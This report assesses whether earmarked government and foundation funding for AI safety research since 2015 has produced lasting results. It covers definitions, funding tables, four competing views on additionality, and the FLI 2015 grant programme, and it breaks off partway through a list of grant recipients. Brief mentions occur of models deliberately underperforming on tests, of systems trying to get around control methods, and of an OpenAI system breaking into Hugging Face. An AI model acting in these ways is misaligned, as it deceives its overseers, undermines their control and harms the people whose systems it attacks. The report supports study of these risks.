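# Has public and philanthropic funding for AI safety research produced durable results?

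## What counts as earmarked safety funding, and how much there has been

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects, and how to notice when they don't. The field's first institutes, in the 2000s, worked on philosophy and mathematics. Since about 2020, most of the work has been experiments on the large neural networks behind chatbots and software agents. The companies that build those systems pay for part of it. Foundations have earmarked money for it since 2015, and several governments have set up their own institutes and programmes since 2023.

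Some AI safety researchers train language models to give answers that people prefer. Nobody can write a complete rule for what makes an answer helpful, so they show people two answers from a model, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the choices. The first model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities by giving them a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and recording how far they get. A neural network is a huge set of numbers that no engineer wrote, so interpretability researchers search its internal activity for patterns that stand for particular ideas. They then alter a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

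The boundary of AI safety research is partly a matter of choice. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found no accepted definition when it set out to count safety papers, so it wrote its own: research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. Safety has to be the paper's main subject, which excludes papers on faster training methods and unrelated papers that include a short impact assessment. The definition covers work on malicious inputs, badly specified goals, monitoring, bias and explaining a system's decisions. It excludes most privacy research, as well as research that uses AI against problems that exist independently of AI, such as crime or computer intrusion.

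ETO made this definition broad on purpose, and it comes close to "trustworthy AI", the term governments often prefer. Trustworthy AI covers reliability, security, fairness between groups, privacy, and accountability to the people a system affects. A study of whether a credit-scoring model treats women and men alike counts as trustworthy AI research, and as safety research under ETO's rules, but a foundation worried about losing control of very capable systems would probably not fund it from its safety budget. A broader label also makes relabelling easier, because a group can more readily qualify for a programme's money by describing a problem it has studied for years in the programme's terms.

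### What it would mean for a result to last

Earmarked funding is money that a government or foundation reserves for research on AI safety or trustworthiness. It excludes companies' own budgets and general research grants that happen to support such work. A durable result is a finding, tool, dataset, organisation or career that people still use, maintain or build on after the funding that produced it has ended. Such a result might have happened without the earmarked money. Additionality is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. Displacement occurs when a grant pays for work that another source would have paid for.

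Suppose a foundation gives a university laboratory $600,000 over three years to find ways to detect language models that deliberately underperform on tests. At the end, the laboratory has a paper, software that runs the tests, and a new PhD graduate.

A funded paper has produced a durable result if later researchers rely on its method and its finding holds for newer models. Its permanent place in an archive isn't evidence of this, and citations are only partial evidence because many are made out of courtesy. Software breaks when the models and code libraries it depends on change, so its durability depends on whether anyone has repaired it since the grant ended and who still runs it. Citations can miss this use, since a testing institute might run a tool every week without citing it. A funded student counts as retained if she is still doing safety research five years later, even at an AI company,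 but not if she has stayed at the university and moved to medical imaging.

All three could last even if the grant added little. The department might have had a scholarship ready for the same student. In that case the scholarship went to somebody else instead, and no evaluator of the grant would think to look for any good that came of that.

Many real organisations have several backers at once, which makes it harder to tell how much difference each one made. The non-profit research group FAR.AI announced over $30 million of commitments from 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters include Coefficient Giving (the field's largest foundation, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET. If one of them had declined, the others might have given more, or FAR.AI might have done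 less, and we can't tell which from a list of donors. The donors are also not entirely separate, since CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

### How the money reaches researchers

Agency grants are the most familiar route. An agency such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) calls for proposals, academics submit projects, other academics rank them, and the winners get a few years of funding with fairly loose conditions. The NSF's programme of this kind, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy, so a government programme can include foundation money.

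Defence agencies work differently. At DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a programme manager sets a technical goal, contracts teams to pursue it, and tests them against milestones. DARPA ran GARD, its programme on inputs doctored to deceive AI systems, this way. The British agency ARIA has borrowed much of the approach for its Safeguarded AI programme.

Government institutes both do research and pay for it. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff test new models, and it also gives grants to outsiders through a fund called the Alignment Project, which OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences have helped finance. An institute's headline budget is therefore a poor guide to how much money reaches universities or non-profits.

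Foundations have the most discretion over their grants. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, finds most of its grants through its own staff's research rather than applications. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the foundation approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

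Regranting funds delegate the decision a step further, by giving budgets to chosen individuals who make grants on their own judgement. Manifund, an online platform, has done this for AI safety every year since 2023. Its *Regranting in 2026* gives speed, low friction and the chance to be proactive as the reasons. In August 2023, four people used these budgets to give a combined $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Large funders give little attention to grants of that size, which regranting is meant to cover.

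Some safety funding falls between philanthropy and company spending. The OpenAI Foundation has an AI Resilience programme for technical work on reducing AI's risks. This report counts it as a foundation because that is its legal form, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with that of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models). More such money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares.

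### The main programmes since 2015

The table gives announced or recorded sums in the currency of the announcement. Several rows overlap, so the column has no meaningful total.

| Years | Programme or purpose | Funder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | Grant rounds | Future of Life Institute | $39.0 million |
| 2015–2024 | Technical safety grants, annual totals | Open Philanthropy | $304.5 million |
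| 2016, for two years | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | General support for OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million |
| 2019, for five years | CSET, a policy research centre | Open Philanthropy | $55 million |
| 2020–2025 | Grant rounds | Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn) | $144.0 million |
| 2022 | Grants to named AI safety recipients | FTX Future Fund | $18.7 million |
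| From 2023 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with Open Philanthropy | $20 million |
| From 2023 | Taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | UK government | £100 million |
| Fiscal year 2024 | GARD, that year only | DARPA | $10 million |
| From 2024 | Safeguarded AI | ARIA (UK) | £59 million |
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | US government | $10 million |
| From 2024, for five years | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canadian government | C$50 million |
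| 2024 | Technical safety, security and field-building | Open Philanthropy | $168 million |
| 2025 | The same portfolio | Coefficient Giving | $351 million |
| 2025 | Research on the science of AI safety | Schmidt Sciences | $10 million |
| From 2025, for four years | Australian AI Safety Institute | Australian government | A$29.9 million |
| 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion (expected) |
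| 2026 | Resolution, a new alignment research organisation | Coefficient Giving | $160 million |
| 2026 | Additional money for the AI Security Institute | UK government | £120 million |

Field-building, in the later rows, is spending meant to create researchers, organisations and venues, and not one particular finding.

The last row comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The £120 million, or $161 million at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, is for testing AI systems and developing technical standards. The same package includes £165 million for defence against biological threats, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Most of this additional money is for using AI against other dangers, which ETO's definition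 excludes. Depending on the definition, a headline figure for British spending on "AI security" could be the £120 million or the total for the package.

### Adding it up

A 2026 genealogy of the field is an attempt to put its whole history into one dataset. It records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and covers 129 actors and 18 lines of research. Each row holds one fact with its year, actor, type, source, any sum of money and the compiler's confidence rating. The sources include funders' announcements, tax filings, government pages and archived copies of web pages no longer online.

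The dataset separates several forms of funding. Itemised grants, each a stated sum from a named funder in a given year, total $763.6 million across 79 entries. Donors' published annual totals are kept apart because adding them to the grants would count the same dollars twice. The dataset also lists separately $268.5 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, on which investors expect a return, and a loose group of pledges and estimates. Pledges may not be paid in full. The FTX Future Fund promised about $160 million at its launch, but it folded when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its recorded payments to named AI safety recipients total $18.7 million.

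| Kind of funder | Funder | Itemised grants, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | Open Philanthropy | 176.8 |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 144.0 |
| | Future of Life Institute | 39.0 |
| | FTX Future Fund | 18.7 |
| | Seven smaller donors | 36.8 |
| | *All philanthropic* | *415.4* |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute | 159.0 |
| | ARIA (UK) | 74.0 |
| | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 36.5 |
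| | National Science Foundation (US) | 20.0 |
| | Australian AI Safety Institute | 19.7 |
| | US AI Safety Institute | 10.0 |
| | DARPA (US) | 10.0 |
| | EU AI Office | 9.8 |
| | *All government* | *339.0* |
| Corporate | AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | 9.2 |

One of the dataset's main findings is that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Philanthropy is still ahead over the whole period, as the table shows, so the claim must be about yearly funding. It may be right for 2023. The British taskforce's £100 million and the NSF's $20 million total about $145 million, compared with roughly $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $42 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But that total counts the whole British sum in 2023, the year it was announced.

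After 2023 the finding looks wrong. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $519 million across 2024 and 2025 in technical safety, security and field-building alone, about one and a half times the total of all government entries in the dataset. In August 2026 the foundation committed another $352 million to the same portfolio, which also exceeds the government total. About three quarters of that government total is announced programme budgets, some running for four or five years, rather than money already paid out.

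The dataset misses so much mostly because it depends on what funders publish and when. It records $28 million in technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy for 2024, a sixth of what the foundation now reports for that year under its wider heading. The smaller figure comes from the foundation's public grants database. A count of that database with two months of 2024 left gave the same $28 million, and a foundation staff member replied at the time that some approved grants were not on the website yet. The foundation also lists much of its field-building separately, as capacity building.

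The dataset also leaves out most small grants. It has 79 itemised entries for the entire period, while the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of philanthropic funders, lists 226 grants by Coefficient and 234 by Manifund in 2025 alone. Some of the 79 entries are a fund's total for a whole year, so the gap in dollars is smaller than the gap in numbers. Government funding is incomplete too. GARD ran for several years, but the dataset covers only one. It gives no sum for TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm on hidden sabotage in AI models, or for the institutes in Singapore, Germany and India. It also includes no Chinese funders and no money distributed in 2026, by far the largest year.

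Replacing the dataset's Open Philanthropy entry with the foundation's annual totals up to 2023 and its own figures for 2024 and 2025 gives a rough corrected total of about $1.4 billion by the end of 2025. This total mixes narrower and wider definitions, and it surely counts some dollars twice because they passed through two funders. Still, $764 million is better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

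The rows of the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $540 million of philanthropic giving in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion or so in 2026. Of the 2026 total, Coefficient accounts for $1 billion, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy for $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million. Some of these figures are guesses. Longview's, for instance, is twice the rise in a running total on its website over the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is extrapolated from $130 million of announced grants. If they are even roughly right, foundations will have given more in 2026 than foundations and governments together gave in all the years before. Most of the money ever earmarked for AI safety would then be less than two years old. Much of the work it pays for has barely begun, so any verdict on durability has to rest on the smaller amount given earlier.

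### Beside the spending on AI itself

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, will invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). At that rate, they invest the equivalent of the dataset's $764 million in about eight hours. The $1.8 billion in philanthropic safety funding expected for 2026 is about 0.2% of that $828 billion.

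The comparison is lopsided because the $828 billion is capital spending on data centres, chips and other infrastructure, much of which will serve paying customers for years and has little to do with developing new models. A single developer's spending is a fairer comparison. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, nearly fourteen times what all the funders in the bulletin gave that year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports $8.945 billion for the same item in the first half of 2026. Presumably some of this spending also goes to serving customers.

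Safety funding has grown faster than the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, but from a very low base. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that their capital spending has nearly tripled in two years, to more than $720 billion. Coefficient's commitments are on course to grow about sixfold over the same period. None of the totals above includes what the developers spend on safety research from their own budgets, which could be large.

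## Four answers and the questions that divide them

Whether the earmarked money mattered depends partly on what the developers would have paid for without it. Some writers think companies and ordinary academics would have done most of the same research. Others credit the grants with creating a field that barely existed in 2015. A third view is that there was never enough money for a fair test, and a fourth is that reserving money for safety was a mistake. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and Coefficient Giving's staff have supplied arguments for two of them.

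### The money built a field

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2016 it put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. Berger and Oehlsen, the foundation's chief executive and president, write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that nobody knew what would help. The staff couldn't tell, for instance, whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would make a disaster less likely or just favour countries with looser standards.

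So the foundation paid for academic research, policy institutes and training, and left its grantees free to disagree with it and each other. It presumably expected trained people and working institutions to be useful whichever danger turned out to be the real one. Berger and Oehlsen also think companies have weak commercial reasons to invest in safety, so there is work for a foundation to fund.

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, calls the early forecast and the field-building "very prescient in hindsight". The fullest list of successes is in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The foundation supported Cybench, a set of tasks from Percy Liang's group at Stanford that measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology. Testers now use both on new models before release. It also funded Redwood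 Research, a non-profit that developed "AI control", methods meant to keep a system safe even if it tries to get around them. The UK's AI Security Institute now researches AI control too. Theorem, which works on proving that AI-written code is correct, began as a research non-profit and is now a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

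Some outside scholars also give donors part of the credit. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff attribute the movement's rise inside leading AI companies partly to its close ties with major philanthropists. They think its presence in those companies then helped it move from a niche into the mainstream.

Still, most of the case comes from a funder judging its own work, in essays partly meant to attract other donors. The foundation chose the examples and gives no matching list of grants that failed. Not all the examples have outlived their grants, either. Theorem and the British control research now have other backers, but in 2025 Berger still counted MATS among the programmes "that we fund". The benchmarks' users include the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Berger, who puts the cost of the agent benchmarks at roughly $25 million,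 also notes that new benchmarks regularly become obsolete soon after release.

### Much of it would have happened anyway

A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts this view most bluntly. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money, and many AI safety donors belong to it.) The commenter suggests that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box. From the outside, there seems to be a good argument that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement.

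*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post, supplies a mechanism. A company benefits commercially from some safety work, because accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity, so it will spend on safety until the next dollar would earn more by making the model more capable. Suppose that point comes at $100 million for stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers. If a foundation then pays a non-profit for $10 million of the same work and publishes the results, the company needs to spend only $90 million to get the same protection. It can put the other $10 million into capabilities, which leaves the total amount of safety work unchanged.

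This argument depends on the funded work being a close substitute for the company's own, so it is much weaker for research with little commercial value, such as ways to check that countries are keeping to an AI treaty. According to the post, there is also a second mechanism by which even extra safety work may cancel itself out over time. Fewer visible accidents cause less alarm, so companies and governments make less effort later.

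The author doesn't, however, apply the argument to most past grants. Commercial incentives for the relevant research were low until recently, and the author thinks this sort of displacement "hasn't played a very large role so far". Those incentives changed when an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that is right, the argument applies better to the money foundations are giving now than to what they gave in 2018.

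A commenter called Dan disagreed about the earlier period. Dan was helping to deploy AI models in hospital radiology clinics, and the team had to build additional models to catch unusual images and check that a scan showed the right part of the body. To Dan, every company deploying AI seemed to have similar problems and a strong commercial reason to solve them. Dan concluded that much of the work at Anthropic and Redwood was far from neglected and that donors were putting too much into it. The comment seems to date from before Redwood took up AI control. Dan made an exception for research into how models work at the level of individual components. Academics were publishing a great deal on explaining AI decisions, but Dan estimated that over 90% of it contributed very little to that kind of understanding.

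Dan was replying to Leech, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, who argues that academics outside the safety movement contribute about as much to it as the movement's own researchers do. Leech starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimates what share of their work is relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the share of that research that also helps with the safety of present systems. S is the share of AI research aimed directly at the safety of present systems. SL is the share of all this safety work that would also help with much more advanced AI. Leech then discounts the result by 80%, assuming that a unit of adjacent work is worth a fifth of a unit of dedicated work.

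With invented values of 90% for C, 5% for CS, 2% for S and 20% for SL, the relevant share is 1.3%. Out of 90,000 academics, that is 1,170 people, or 234 after the discount. For comparison, one round-up of safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. If SL is 2% instead, the 234 falls to 23. Nobody has measured SL, and it depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like.

A commenter called Buck gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. Buck thought that alignment needs focused attention, that people working on something else seldom help with its core problems, and that dedicated researchers had done perhaps 70% of the valuable work. Leech had found nine notable academic contributions over two decades, and Buck pointed out that Leech rated two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 alone above them. Leech answered that the nine were only examples. Another commenter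 didn't know whether researchers' work is 10% or 98% less useful when they don't have the long-term problem in mind. Looking back on the post, Leech decided that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

Leech did not claim that donors had wasted their money, and still considered the field highly neglected relative to its importance. Leech's dedicated group includes the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't separate people with safety grants from people without them. It supports the narrower point that ordinary research budgets may have paid for a good deal of relevant work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that public and non-profit institutions are the main supporters of AI research generally, and found industry funding behind 9% of papers at top AI conferences in 2022.

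Interpretability seems to have grown without much earmarked money. *A genealogy of AI safety* records only about $1 million in interpretability grants, though researchers now publish hundreds of papers a year on the subject. It doesn't conclude that grants were unnecessary, and its dataset misses too many of them to show that.

### There was too little money, and too few people chose where it went

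Coefficient Giving makes part of this case itself. It estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate risks in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. It also admits that it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and in 2025 it said it was playing catch-up.

The delay had causes besides a shortage of money. Peter Favaloro, who works on the foundation's technical grants, wrote in a forum comment that the programme had been held back by a lack of grantmaking staff, and that people with the technical knowledge were hard to hire. But when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, Favaloro says, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. A larger budget would not have produced more of them straight away, though it might have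 encouraged people to develop some.

Other gaps came from what the foundation could or would fund. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* lists most work on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers) as below the foundation's bar. Many think tanks outside the US didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Todd also thought the foundation was probably giving too little to technical non-profits such as FAR.AI, and he too mentions the foundation's hiring problems.

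Critics of the narrow allocation tend to start with who makes the decisions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism, who pay for much of the field and for the programmes that train its researchers. Funders and researchers often live in the same few cities and know each other socially. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, has hired from frontier developers and from Coefficient Giving. It began as a project of the research centre of Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts in good faith. The greater worry is that a small group will come to share the same mistakes and put most of the money behind a few ideas. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

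Some critics say the result is a field that leans too heavily towards computer science. Campos and Schiff call its focus on technical over social problems unusual for philanthropy, and they repeat other scholars' description of it as a "near-monoculture". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that past grant programmes, including the British institute's Alignment Project, have mainly funded technical alignment, and that research with human participants costs more and needs grants that allow for it.

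Campos and Schiff argue that narrow allocation is also harder to correct because some of the harms donors want to prevent may appear only in the future, which leaves donors with little feedback on which grants are working. A malaria charity can count cases, but a foundation worried about losing control of AI has to rely much more on its staff's judgement, so it matters a lot if the staff all think alike.

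Berger and Oehlsen reply that they have deliberately funded people who disagree with them. One group they supported found that language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens, and another found that current models didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. They also ran a contest for essays that would influence their views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged their thinking. This is decent evidence that they are open to argument, though people who disagree about biological risk can still come from the same few institutions. Coefficient Giving concedes its share of the funding is concentrated, and says other donors could correct its blind spots.

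People who call for more funding don't always want it earmarked for safety. In 2024 a Semafor columnist, writing about the finding that safety made up only 2% of AI research, wanted a massive increase in grants and computing power for academics to do AI research in general.

People can excuse almost any disappointing result by saying that earlier budgets were too small for a fair test. That excuse will be weaker for the far larger sums funders are now providing. People who use it should be able to say what they expect this money to produce, and by when.

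### Earmarking is the wrong tool

Hardly anyone argues against earmarking outright. The Semafor columnist comes closest, suggesting that elected officials who care about safety would probably achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI law. The rest of the case against earmarking has to be pieced together from complaints about how earmarked money affects researchers.

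One complaint is that some of this work is existing research under a new label. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's individual components, became popular with AI safety students and funders, but researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of computers and language, had been doing related work for years. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why some of these academics took up the new name: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Others in natural language processing complain that newcomers keep rediscovering existing methods. So the label may have attracted some people who would have done similar research anyway and others who repeated finished work.

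A commenter on Leech's post said they knew of people in France who had won AI funding for a project of no use to AI. The commenter gave no details, and the money was for AI in general, not AI safety in particular, so the example only illustrates how a popular funding category can attract unrelated work.

The other complaint is that funders end up choosing which research gets done. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in the area. If Hendrycks is right, a few people's enthusiasm led many students into a subject that may not reward their effort, and a wider group of reviewers might have prevented this. *Studying People to Study AI* likewise warns that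 institutions influence which research agendas look legitimate. But it recommends that funders properly fund research on people, rather than that they stop choosing what to support.

Applicants for general research grants need good reviews from other academics, and until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. American federal agencies still have limited interest in it, Transformer reports. In 2015, a foundation that funded AI research in general would therefore probably have supported very little work on alignment. The objection is stronger today. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so reviewers are less likely to dismiss it and more researchers have a reason to borrow its vocabulary.

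### Where the answers part

Do the people the grants supported still work on AI safety? Coefficient Giving's account predicts that many do, and low retention would seriously weaken it. High retention would support it, but the grants might still have added little, because a researcher who would have joined Anthropic's safety team anyway also counts as retained. If those who left safety research returned to the subjects they had studied before the grant, that would suggest relabelling and strengthen the case against earmarking.

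Finished programmes, most of them governmental, are useful evidence because they have end dates. If people still use a programme's tools or data years afterwards, earmarking can work, even with a limited budget. If a well-funded programme left nothing that anyone uses, that would weaken both the claim that the money built something lasting and the claim that disappointing results come from a lack of money. It would also give critics of earmarking a good example.

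Those who credit the grants and those who think they added little disagree mostly about what would have happened without them. Evidence that companies or general research budgets would have paid for the same work would favour the sceptics. It would also weaken the call for larger budgets, since bigger grants could displace more of that other spending. If there were evidence that nobody else would have paid, at least for some years, Coefficient Giving could compare its list of successes with what would have happened without the grants, which the list does not currently do.

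Use by frontier developers is harder to interpret, because the methods that every developer adopts are also the ones developers would most likely have funded without a grant. Adoption supports the claim that grants built something only if they made the method available sooner, or made it better than the developers' own version would have been. If developers ignore the research, that weakens the foundation's claim to have reduced risks, but it doesn't settle the value of research meant for systems that don't exist yet.

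Studies of targeted research funding in other fields are mainly evidence about whether earmarking works. If earmarked money has brought new researchers into a subject and kept them there, the general objection to earmarking is much weaker, and it is more plausible that AI safety mostly needed larger and better-spread grants. If scientists mostly rewrote old proposals to fit, or dropped the subject when the money stopped, critics of earmarking have the better case. The comparison with AI safety will be loose for any field, such as malaria research, whose funders can count what they are trying to reduce.

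## What early philanthropic grants left behind, and whether the people stayed

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, ran the first competition for AI safety grants. The funded projects could last three years at most, so they should all have ended by about 2018. Few other philanthropic programmes are old enough for anyone to see what remains after the funding ends.

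### The 2015 programme

The competition followed a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Leading AI researchers signed the letter, and Elon Musk responded by promising $10 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million of it in a first round. Projects had to make AI more reliable or more beneficial, not more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more powerful.

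FLI also tried not to displace other funding. It wanted research too speculative, long-term or uncommercial for anyone else to support. It warned applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the NSF, DARPA or a company's research budget.

About 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2015 AI safety grants, and 37 won. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), applicants asked for $105 million, and FLI could cover only about 7% of that. FLI's figures for the total awarded differ. The annual report gives $7.1 million, FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million, and the recommended amounts for the 37 projects add up to $6.7 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford received $1.5 million for a centre on AI strategy and policy. Four grants paid for conferences and teaching. The other 32 went to research projects and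 averaged just under $150,000, often for three years' work.

Two of FLI's choices kept budgets down. Universities charge research grants for buildings and administration, often at more than half of direct costs in the US. FLI capped this overhead at 15%, and some applicants weren't sure whether they should negotiate the cap with their universities. FLI had also advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. After the first round, following comments from its expert reviewers, it told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. Ten of the 32 research grants were for less than that.

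Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to the programme, thought FLI could have explained this advice better. Some applicants told its staff they were considering withdrawing because the proposals were long and the grants modest. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why few winning projects involved deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The term appears in only one of the 37 project titles, that of Fuxin Li's study at Georgia Tech of when a deep network will be wrong. Nearly all leading AI systems are now based on deep learning, so the first safety programme gave little funding to work on the technology that most safety researchers went on to study.

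Musk's donation had to go out in three equal yearly parts, so FLI couldn't have spent all of it if it funded any one- or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy also made room for these shorter projects with its contribution, and its staff helped other applicants stretch their budgets over three years.

Open Philanthropy thought it "fairly likely" that some winners of the competition would have found money elsewhere. It didn't consider this a major concern, because it also wanted the competition to go well for the academics who took part. A good researcher who lost might have given up on the subject.

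### What the funder found halfway through

As promised, Open Philanthropy published a follow-up on the projects after they had been running for a year and a half. It reported that the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. It offered these numbers only as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered the ideas. The staff's judgements on groups of projects are more informative.

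| Staff view | Projects |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the programme | 9 |
| Policy and strategy work, some of it likely to have happened anyway | 6 |
| Work by people in effective altruism who might well have done something similar anyway | 8 |
| Rationality training, which Open Philanthropy later funded separately | 2 |

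The groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, so at least eight have no verdict. For nine projects, the staff claimed fairly directly that the grants led to work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. For the 14 in the policy and effective altruism groups, they suspected that at least some of the work didn't depend on the grants. Those 14 projects are hard to reconcile with FLI's aim of funding only what nobody else would.

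The staff could be more exact about Open Philanthropy's own contribution. About eight of the winning projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to give. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Another four winners probably got through the first round only because Dario Amodei argued for them. Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was then advising Open Philanthropy and sat on the review panel.

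The follow-up also contains early evidence of relabelling. Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that addressed safety in name while the researchers continued work they would have done anyway. The small budgets may have encouraged this, since it takes less money to top up an existing project than to start a new one. Many projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

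One benefit extended beyond the grantees. Partly because of FLI's open letter, an NSF official contacted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who held one of the grants. Russell then argued that the NSF should include language similar to the letter's in one of its calls for proposals. Afterward, Open Philanthropy thought academics like him might have more influence over government agencies than it had assumed.

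All of these are interim judgements by people with a stake in the programme. Daniel Dewey, who made many of them, had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. He had low confidence in his ratings because nobody had studied the projects in depth. FLI's staff reviewed the text before it was published. The follow-up leaves most projects unnamed to protect the researchers' reputations, so outsiders can't check the judgements against what happened later.

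### Nine recipients since 2015

This section follows a list of projects chosen before the results were in, because picking the programme's most famous recipients would overstate its success. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, singled out eight of the 37 projects on the day FLI announced them. Three were about learning what people prefer by observing them, and these appear to be the projects of Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. The other five belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Manuela Veloso, Michael Webb, Heather Roff and Bostrom's centre. FLI presumably chose projects that would look good in a press release, so they may be better than its average grant. This section also covers AI Impacts, a small forecasting project that wasn't on the list, because its founder explained what its grant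 would pay for.

Russell received $342,727, the largest of the research grants. A year later he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with Open Philanthropy's support, and the centre has since trained doctoral students in safety research.

Christiano received a $50,000 grant. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises his idea, which was for a system to act as its human operator would have acted if involved. This might keep much of the safety of human control without requiring a person to approve every step. Christiano went on to OpenAI, where he worked on learning from human preferences, and then founded the research centre that METR grew out of. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

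Evans received $227,212 for a 2015 project at Oxford on how to infer people's preferences from their choices, given that people procrastinate and plan badly. He later founded Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. In 2025 he and his colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The programme supported Evans early on, but this finding doesn't build on his 2015 project.

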